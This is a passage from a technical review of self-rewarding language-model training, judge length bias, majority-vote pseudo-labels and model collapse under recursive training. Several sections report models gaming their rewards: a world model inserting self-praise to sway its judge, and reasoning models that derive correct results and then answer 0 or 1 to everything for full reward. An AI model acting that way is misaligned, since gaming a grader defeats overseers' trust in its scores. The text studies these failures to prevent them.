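In this formula, m is the usual DPO quantity for the preferred answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one, d is how many more tokens the preferred answer has, and α was 0.02. At the start of a round, m is 0. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, α · d is 1 and the formula already gives the recorded preference a probability of 73 percent, so training makes only a small adjustment. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the probability is only 27 percent and the first adjustment is 2.7 times as strong as in the longer case. The model therefore learns more from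 preferred answers that are shorter than the rejected ones than from those that are longer.

With this penalty applied from the second round on, answers stayed near 2,000 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4 to 42.1 and then 50.5 percent. But as chat performance improved, the score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell from 73.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third.

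DICE instead subtracts an amount for every character from an answer's reward before choosing the pairs. The right amount is the one that makes preferred and rejected answers equally long on average. With Zephyr trained only on its own data, the first round gave these results:

| Penalty | Average length in characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3 |
| Amount that balances the pairs | 2,109 | 18.9 |
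| Twice that amount | 876 | 14.4 |

Too strong a penalty was thus nearly as harmful as none. Whether answers grow or shrink also depends on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty from their method. Answers shrank almost to nothing under a standard reinforcement learning method that rewarded the outcome.

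Length is the easiest bias to measure, but judges have others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer environment would return after an action. The model learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a note that all the fields were correctly filled in, because this raised the judge's score. The developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check of correctness, which such phrases could not influence.

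### Training the judge as well

A model's grades become less useful if its answers improve but its judging does not. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role to writing and grading answers, in which the model judges its own judgements. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers had the model write seven answers to each prompt and grade each answer 11 times. For each prompt, they took the answer whose grades varied most and had the model compare its judgements of that answer in pairs, picking the more accurate one each time. They then used the best and worst judgements as a preference pair to train the model's judging, alongside the usual pairs of answers.

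The method controls length when it chooses the preferred and rejected answers. If the scores for a prompt run from 1 to 5, for example, it can treat all answers scoring from 4 to 5 as equally good and choose the shortest as the preferred answer. For the rejected answer, it chooses the longest one scoring between 1 and 2. The model that judges the judgements also favoured long text, so the researchers removed pairs in which the preferred judgement was too long.

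They compared the method with self-rewarding training that had the same length control but did not train the judge. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters in both loops. Self-rewarding alone gained 10 points and Meta-Rewarding, which also trains the judge, gained 14, so most of the improvement did not depend on training the judge. The evidence that this training helps comes largely from the last round. The two methods were less than a point apart after the third round, and the researchers trained the judge only in the first two.

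One self-rewarding loop improved for four rounds, while Chen and colleagues' version, on a similar Llama model, got worse in the third. The longer-lasting loop first trained the model on human rankings, then in each round sampled 5,000 prompts from a pool of 20,000 and averaged 11 grades for each answer. Any of these differences could explain why it kept improving for longer. It also started from a model that Meta had already trained extensively on human feedback.

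*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) builds each preference pair from a rejected answer by an earlier version of the model and a preferred answer by a later version, so that the two answers stay distinct as the model improves. The first model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 20.5 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the first round of ordinary self-rewarding.

### ALMA: ten rounds of improvement

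Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, kept a loop improving for ten rounds at Meta. They started with the Llama 3 8B base model, 5,000 example answers and 4,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 10. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model as a judge and two others on the example answers. Each round then went as follows:

1. Choose 50,000 unused prompts from a pool of 100 million that the base model wrote, taking each from a different cluster of similar prompts.
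2. Write 200 answers to each prompt, a third from the latest model and the rest from the two initial ones.
3. Keep the answer that the judge scores highest.
4. Fine-tune the base model again on the data from all rounds so far.

The judge improved most when the team averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If the judge gives 9 a probability of 60 percent and 8 a probability of 40 percent, the score is 8.6 instead of 9. This makes it possible to rank 200 answers, many of which would otherwise tie. Averaging raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 67 to 85 percent, and training it on 20,000 of its own scores then raised accuracy to 86 percent. On the hard chat comparisons, however, it was right only 54 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

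A separate reward model called Armo, which had no part in the training, scored the results. Round 1 is the initial fine-tuning on example answers:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best answers | 7.78 | 7.89 | 7.99 | 8.07 | 8.15 | 8.20 | 8.34 |
| DPO instead of imitation | – | 7.99 | 8.03 | 8.07 | 8.12 | 8.16 | – |

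Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was trained with millions of human annotations, scored 8.41. On AlpacaEval 2, the two models had nearly equal length-controlled win rates, 22.8 percent for ALMA and 22.9 percent for Meta's model. The gains shrank from about 0.1 in each of the first two rounds of the loop to an average of less than 0.03 per round in the last five. Yasunaga and colleagues also found that rounds began to add less after the tenth.

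They credit restarting from the base model, using new prompts and taking answers from several checkpoints with preventing an earlier plateau. Restarting avoids building on an overfitted model, and keeping the old data preserves everything from earlier rounds. Their published tests vary the prompts and the source of the answers, but do not isolate the effect of restarting or keeping old data. Because the data accumulated, the last model also trained on ten times as many new examples as the first one in the loop, which alone may account for some of its advantage.

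One test suggests that the improved model's answers were hardly better training data than those of its predecessors, at least early on. In the third round, the MT-Bench score was 7.55 with answers from all three models, 7.53 with answers from only the latest model and 7.51 with answers from only the first two. Most of the gain probably came from picking the best of 200 answers, which required 10 million answers per round and took about five days on 512 H100 graphics processors.

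ALMA is also less self-contained than the paper claims. The example answers given to its base model came from Daring-Anteater, the dataset of conversations Wang and colleagues had used to train Llama 3 70B, which was mostly generated by other companies' models, Mixtral and Nemotron-4.

### Constitutions and repetitive output

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, gives the model written principles to judge its answers by. Zhang (2025) tested it in *Constitution or Collapse?* on Llama 3 8B, which is much smaller than Anthropic's model of about 52 billion parameters. The model answered harmful questions, criticised its answers using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. Zhang then trained it on 10,000 of the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model answered each question twice, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, and Zhang used DPO to train the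 model on 5,000 such pairs.

The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71 to 42 percent. The MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the score on follow-up questions dropped by a full point. The model also began to end its answers by repeating polite phrases that offered more help and wished the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the rewritten answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned to repeat itself from these answers and began repeating whole sentences too.

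Zhang calls this model collapse, but it happened after a single pass, and the paper does not measure the loss of rare content. The experiment shows how one fault in self-written data can spoil a model's output even with a strong outside judge, because GPT-4o was choosing the less harmful answer, not checking for repetition. Zhang also suggests that larger models avoid the problem, but the study trained only one size of model, so it cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between this experiment and Anthropic's.

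*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later student project by Zhang, used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, loops and unfinished sentences, both from the rewritten answers and from the pairs of answers before GPT-4o judged them. GPT-4o-mini was not allowed to change how willing an answer was to help. Training then ran smoothly, and by the end the model favoured the preferred answer in 68 percent of pairs, up from 32 percent. The project did not establish whether the repetition stopped, because it had prepared tests of the finished model's output but not yet run them.

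### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical account of why these loops can overcome a poor start. They replace the judge with something simpler, the model's own log-probability:

r(answer) = log p(answer)

Each round rewards answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous model. Without sampling error, this would raise every answer's probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescale, so the most likely answer would gain probability whether or not it is correct. With a power of 2, for example, three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent would move to about 66, 24 and 11 percent.

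The theory measures the quality of the starting model by κ₀, the average of 1 / p(top answer) over all prompts. If the model always gives its top answer a probability of 1 percent, κ₀ is 100. A single round cannot reliably fix a model with a high κ₀. For some problems, whatever the algorithm, the new model gives its top answer a probability of 50 percent or less on a share of prompts that is at least of the order of √(κ₀/n), where n is the number of training examples.

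Several rounds can do better. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about:

(1 / (γ · δ · √n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2) ]

The constant c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The proof requires both to be above zero and assumes that the model can represent the best solution to each round's training problem.

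Only the second term in the square brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks with every round. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100, the expression in brackets equals 20 after one round, 13.0 after two, 10.9 after three and 10.3 after four. Most of the gain therefore comes in the first three rounds, as in many of the experiments. The first term remains however many rounds are run, and only more examples per round can reduce its effect.

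The bound is much less informative about long answers. If a model gives each token of its top answer a probability of 90 percent, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.003 percent. With c that low and the same 10,000 examples, the bound is above 100 percent for any ordinary γ, however many rounds there are, so it rules nothing out. The proof also assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain, because c and γ cover every round.

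The largest omission in Fu and colleagues' theory is correctness. It defines the model's most likely answer as "optimal", so a model that becomes confident in a wrong answer counts as a success. The theory guarantees growing confidence, which helps only if the starting model's most likely answers are mostly good. It also assumes that all answers are equally long, so it cannot explain why answers grow longer. In practice, the total log-probability would tend to favour short answers, because every extra token lowers it, while the judges in the experiments favoured long ones. And since the bound can only fall or level off, it does not explain why Chen and colleagues' models got worse in the third round. Majority-vote rewards, which treat a model's most common answer as correct, also reinforce the answers the model is already likely to give.

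## Majority vote as the answer key

A mathematics problem usually has one short answer, so a model can grade its own solutions without a grading prompt. The model solves each problem many times, and the training program treats the most common final answer as correct. This answer is called the pseudo-label. Every solution that ends in it gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model's answers determine the pseudo-labels for the next batch of problems. Each training step is therefore a separate round, and a single run can contain hundreds.

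Suppose a model solves a problem eight times. Five solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The usual training methods push each solution up or down by its reward minus the average reward for that problem:

| Final answer | Number of solutions | Push under majority vote | Push if the key is 12 | Push if the key is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 2 | −0.625 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
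| 9 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

If 12 is right, voting trains the model exactly as the true answer would. If 15 is right, voting strengthens the mistake and suppresses the two correct solutions, so 12 will probably win by more next time. Once all eight solutions agree, every push is zero, so the model learns nothing more from that problem, even if its answer is wrong.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. In one, the model's favourite answer is wrong. In the other, a small sample happens to miss the favourite. For a problem with two possible answers, m samples and a chance ρ that any one solution is right, they show that:

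chance that the vote misses the model's favourite ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

With ρ = 0.6 and 200 samples, the vote is wrong at most 1.8 percent of the time. With ρ = 0.4 and the same number of samples, the wrong answer becomes the favourite, and the vote is right at most 1.8 percent of the time. When a problem has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30 percent of the time, provided the model's mistakes are scattered over many others.

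### Early gains and a sudden fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. At each training step, the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each. The team trained a second copy on the true answers and tested both on unseen problems from three competitions.

| Training problems | Number | Majority vote compared with true answers |
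|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About equal, but accuracy collapsed after more than two passes |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | About equal |
| DAPO (harder competition problems) | 17,398 | Reached about 75% of the final accuracy, then collapsed |

At its peak, training with majority-vote answers roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three training sets. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the model trained with true answers kept improving slowly. As accuracy fell, the average reward rose sharply and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from the original model's. By step 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with a few incoherent words and the answer 1. All 32 solutions agreed, so they all earned full reward. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on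 DAPO.

A model can earn full reward under this scheme by solving each problem consistently or by giving the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the constant answer is easier to learn when the problems are hard. To test this, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, as measured by how often the original model solved each problem. They made three passes through this subset, which took about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Accuracy did not fall, and it ended close to the level reached by training on all of DAPO with true answers. Training on the problems with the largest majorities also worked, and selecting those problems requires no true answers.

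The average reward on the easy problems quickly approached 1 and settled around 0.9. When all the solutions to a problem agree, the reward doesn't change the model, so the model had little left to gain from switching to a constant answer. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why it didn't collapse within the same amount of computing, but say it still might with more training. Wrong majorities are presumably rarer on easy problems, which would also help.

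They also found that true answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to show when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

### The answer is always 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same failure outside mathematics. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and used majority vote as one of several imperfect rewards. On science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, having learned to end its solutions with the answer 0 whatever the problem.

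The team printed two solutions from step 846. In the first, the model had to find how much sugar to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given strength. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the second, it had to find the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to the wheel's speed. It derived the right formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Both solutions earned full reward because all the other attempts at those problems had also ended in 0.

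This is reward hacking rather than the loss of rare content, though researchers often call it model collapse. Qwen2.5-3B could still do the chemistry, but it had learned to score well by answering 0 regardless of the question. Keeping old human text in the training data, the usual way to protect rare content, would not have lowered the reward for that answer. New problems would not have helped either, because answering 0 earns full reward on those too.

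### Conditions for success

Of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained by majority vote, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved and stayed stable, on both mathematics and science. Llama 3.2 3B's rewards rose on mathematics while its test scores fell. When the team replaced the vote with a reward for the model's confidence in its own words, every model collapsed.

They found an early sign of success in how long the reward kept rising. They call a run saturated once its average reward reaches 99 percent of its maximum. When trained on just eight mathematics problems with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and gained 29.7 points on the MATH-500 test, while Llama 3.2 3B took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Wrong labels also did more harm to models that saturated quickly. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70 percent of the labels were wrong,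 while Llama's results were already worse at 50 percent.

The main difference between Llama and Qwen was in faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model judged that many of Llama's correct answers did not follow from its reasoning, and Llama had probably memorised them. A lack of variety did not explain Llama's failure, because its solutions were more varied than Qwen's.

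Rahman and colleagues then tried to better prepare a Llama 3.2 3B base model for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning and another on the same problems with only the finished solutions. Under majority vote, only the copy with full reasoning improved substantially. It improved much more if the team had first continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This combination of continued pretraining and full reasoning also worked best with very few problems and with mostly wrong labels.

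In these experiments, majority vote worked when the model already knew the subject and reasoned its way to its answers. However, the team had fine-tuned the model only on reasoning that ended in the correct answer, so the method had used an answer key at an earlier stage.

### How wrong votes can cancel out

Even in successful runs, many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation of why they do so little harm. A training step adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. With batches of 64 or more, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to that problem. A wrong vote therefore matters only if its update points in the same direction as those from other wrong votes. A hundred equal updates add up to a hundred times the size of one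 if they point in the same direction, but only ten times if their directions are unrelated.

To test this, the researchers compared the direction of the total push under different rewards with its direction under true answers. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite, though sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

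| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, with some rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, with some rewards reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, with more rewards reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Errors that followed a rule damaged the direction a lot, while the same number of random errors did no damage. Burns and colleagues similarly found that artificial teachers' errors did less harm when those errors were harder to imitate.

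Training on majority votes also corrected some mistakes on problems outside the training data. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would explain. It had become wrong on only three of the other 68.

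Training on true answers still worked better than training on majority votes. Over all 500 problems, the accuracy of a single solution rose by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with votes. The gap was wider when the final answer was the majority among 64 solutions. That accuracy rose from 74.7 percent to 84.5 after training on true answers, but only to 77.2 after training on votes. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give on its first try an answer it would already have reached by majority vote.

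These runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas the other experiments collapsed after several hundred. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues compared, errors from different steps were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They trained only a Qwen model, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness.

The theory does suggest how a collapse could start. If 0 wrongly wins the vote on several unrelated problems, the errors no longer cancel out, because they all train the model to end its solutions with 0. Each training step then makes 0 more likely to win the vote on other problems. None of these papers traced the start of a collapse closely enough to confirm this.

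Batch size may also matter. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the direction the problems share starts to outweigh their individual differences at 37 to 66 problems per batch, depending on the model. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 per batch. But Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 with batches of 64, so a larger batch alone does not prevent collapse.

### Labels from a slower copy or a rephrased question

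Giving the same answer to every problem is rewarded only if the labels change along with the model. If the label for a problem stays at 7, answering 1 gets no reward. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority votes, taken before training, as labels and never updated them. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes.

However, old labels are less useful for training. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues compared votes from the original model with votes from the current one. The two were right almost equally often, on 33 and 35 percent of problems, but the old votes provided only 63 percent of the useful training signal that true answers would have given, compared with 98 percent for the current votes.

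Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise, in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the votes. After each step, the copy's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

new copy = α · old copy + (1 − α) · student

The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the copy retains 37 percent of its original parameters after 100 steps, and at 0.9999 it retains 99 percent. If the student suddenly starts answering 0, the copy keeps voting for other answers for a while, so the student's reward falls. If the student drifts gradually, the copy could still drift with it.

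In their other method, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each problem without changing its meaning. The majority answer to each version then serves as the answer key for the other. This guards against answers that depend on the wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything still earns full reward.

The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems, fit this reasoning:

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
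|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow copy | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Both | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

Training with rephrased questions was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO, while training with the slow copy was stable on both. Training on true answers gave better results on every test except GSM8K, the easiest of the four. Zhang and colleagues print one solution in which a model trained by ordinary majority vote correctly calculated 109 + 33 = 142 but then answered 0.

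Updating the copy also helped. When the team trained the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO, it scored 88.4 on GSM8K with a frozen copy and 94.0 with a copy slowly updated to follow the student.

### Agreement without correctness

Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods in a harder setting, where the model trains on the unlabelled test problems. They used five models and six tests, and took the score at the end of training instead of the best score during it. Ordinary majority vote collapsed in three of the 30 combinations of model and test. An earlier version of Co-rewarding, which relied on agreement between different versions of a question, also collapsed in three, and beat ordinary voting in only two.

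A run can also seriously damage a model without collapsing completely. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training with ordinary majority voting cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5 to 10.9 percent.

Wang and colleagues propose training more cautiously on problems where the vote is close, because another sample might produce a different winner. Their method pairs solutions that agree with the chosen answer with solutions that disagree, and trains the model to prefer the ones that agree. When the majority is small, it gives more weight to pairs in which the model already ranks the agreeing solution higher, which keeps the update small. It also saves solutions to problems on which the model was once unanimous, and trains on them again if the model's answer later changes. The method raised the 1.5B model's score on the MMLU-Pro questions to 45.3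 percent, and it matched or beat the best of the three rival methods in 24 of the 30 combinations.

Majority voting cannot help when the model is confidently wrong. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8 percent accuracy, so nearly all its majority answers were wrong. During training, the share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose towards 100 percent, while label accuracy stayed near zero and test accuracy fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without a collapse, and suggested that small sets are safer because the model soon settles on an answer to each problem. The 1.5B model's failure shows that a small set does not prevent collapse if those answers are wrong. The more cautious method also collapsed on AIME 2025, because it rates labels by the size of their majorities, and the wrong answers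 had large ones.

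## Repeated training on unchecked model output

In the best-known experiments on model collapse, one model writes text and the next learns to predict it. Nothing scores, filters or corrects the text in between, so the next model lacks even the sometimes wrong target that majority voting provides.

### The *Nature* experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, name three sources of error that build up over such rounds:

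- Statistical error arises because every sample is finite, so some content fails to appear in it. This is the main source, and it would vanish with unlimited data.
- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data. A single bell curve cannot fit data with two separate peaks, however many examples it gets.
- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

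Researchers divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, though *Context Collapse* notes that its average performance can still look stable. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

Statistical error alone can cause both stages. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training sample, an item missing from one sample never returns, and items disappear until only one is left. Each item's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data. An item that made up 0.1 percent of that data therefore has a 99.9 percent chance of eventually disappearing.

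Shumailov and colleagues ran a test on language using OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on them from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the original text, producing an artificial collection of the same size for training the next model.

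In one version, the later rounds used no original text, and Shumailov and colleagues reported a performance loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points. In the other, each round's data included a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance became only slightly worse. The second version also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

In later rounds, more of the generated text consisted of passages that the first model rated as very likely, which is the expected loss of variety. Later models had also learned their predecessors' mistakes, so they wrote some passages that the first model would never have produced. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture, the fifth-round model listed languages, and the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with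 tails of different colours.

Repetition of this kind did not cause the decline. When the team penalised it, the models chose less likely continuations and perplexity doubled. The team's use of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, probably did contribute. Even a perfect model of Wikipedia would produce text with too little variety with beam search.

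### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Each round draws M samples from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The new mean m is the average of the samples, and the new variance v is their average squared distance from m:

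v = (1/M) · sum of (x − m)²

The sum can be rewritten in terms of the old mean:

sum of (x − m)² = sum of (x − μ)² − M · (m − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is Mσ². The average of M samples has a variance of σ²/M, so the second term is σ² on average. Subtracting and dividing by M gives:

expected v = σ² · (1 − 1/M)

The fitted curve is slightly too narrow because m lies in the middle of the samples that happened to come up, and so is closer to them than the true mean is. The next round starts from the narrower curve and narrows it again. After n rounds:

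expected variance = σ² · (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

With M = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With M = 10,000, 99 percent is left.

A typical run keeps less variance than this average, because a few runs that keep much more pull the average up. With M = 100, half of all runs have less than about 13 percent of the original variance left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a decrease outweighs an increase of the same percentage. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves 75 percent of the original variance. With M = 100, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds.

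As the curve narrows, its centre also moves, so the final curve is probably in the wrong place. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected loss of variance. After 100 rounds with M = 100, each is 63 percent of the original variance.

These proofs assume that each model learns only from its predecessor's output, a condition that the team's *Author Correction* (2025) restates after a misprint. They also describe what happens after unlimited rounds, which may be very far off. Schaeffer and colleagues give the expected time to total collapse for a model that reproduces the frequencies of D examples:

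rounds until one item remains ∝ D · H

H is the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With a billion examples, total collapse would take on the order of billions of rounds, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that this result, taken at face value, implies virtually no present threat. Rare content disappears much sooner, sometimes in the first round.

Using larger samples in later rounds can keep the variance from shrinking to zero. If M starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls by more than about 2 percent in total. If M grows by 100 every round, the variance still shrinks towards zero, but it falls by only about 5 percent in the first 100 rounds. *Context Collapse* proves more generally that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or old data stay in use. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) bounds the accumulated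 error when the sample size grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

### Replacing and accumulating data

Developers do not normally throw away their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data at each round with letting them accumulate. Their mathematical case is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each round adds T examples, with random noise of variance σ² in the answers. After n rounds, the expected errors are:

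replace: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n

accumulate: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds there are.

The same pattern appears when the model estimates a single number. Suppose the first estimate is wrong by e₁. The second set of data is generated from that estimate and adds another error, so its average is wrong by e₁ + e₂. If the second set replaces the first, the new estimate has this full error, and every further round adds another error of the same size. If both sets stay in use, the new estimate is their average, which is wrong by e₁ + e₂/2. The third round then adds e₃/3, the fourth e₄/4, and so on. Squaring these fractions and adding them gives the sum in the formula.

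Accumulating also means training on more data each round. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third option, in which the newest model generates a larger set each time, equal in size to the accumulated data, and this set replaces everything before it. With the first round's error as the unit, the three options compare as follows:

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
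|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 1.6 |

The language tests used TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with 470 million tokens. In every round, the team trained a new model from scratch and had it write as many stories as the original collection contained. The figures are losses on original stories, where loss is the logarithm of perplexity and lower is better:

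| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 4, replace with a growing set | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

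Every model got worse when the data was replaced and slightly better when it accumulated. The improvement may be due only to longer training, since the models in the fourth round of accumulation were trained on four times as much text. But the results for the growing set show that more text was not enough without the original stories.

A lower temperature makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 0.3 instead of the usual 1.0, replacement raised GPT-2's perplexity from about 6 to about 19,000 in ten rounds, while accumulation still worked. This supports the suspicion that beam search added to the damage in the *Nature* experiment.

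GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in TinyStories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first data set, whether people or models wrote it. *Collapse or Thrive* later compared three ways of using data in fitting normal distributions, in another kind of density estimation and in fine-tuning language models. It confirmed that collapse can be contained.

Accumulation worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose with accumulated data, though far more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but few had glasses or accessories. The last model had not lost the ability to draw glasses, since it could still reproduce them when given a photograph that contained them.

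### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that even if only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop helping.

They also study linear regression, but with a single round. A share p of the n training examples comes from a generator whose answers follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between its answers and the right ones, leaving noise aside. When n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error on real data is approximately:

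error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduce the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c². Take σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, which Dohmatob and colleagues class as very poor synthetic data:

| Synthetic share | Lowest possible error | Examples at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

With 1 percent synthetic data, there is still a limit, but it is so low that a developer with 10,000 examples would not notice it. Giving the synthetic examples less weight in training lowers the limit further. But as the amount of data grows, the best weight approaches zero, which amounts to discarding the synthetic examples.

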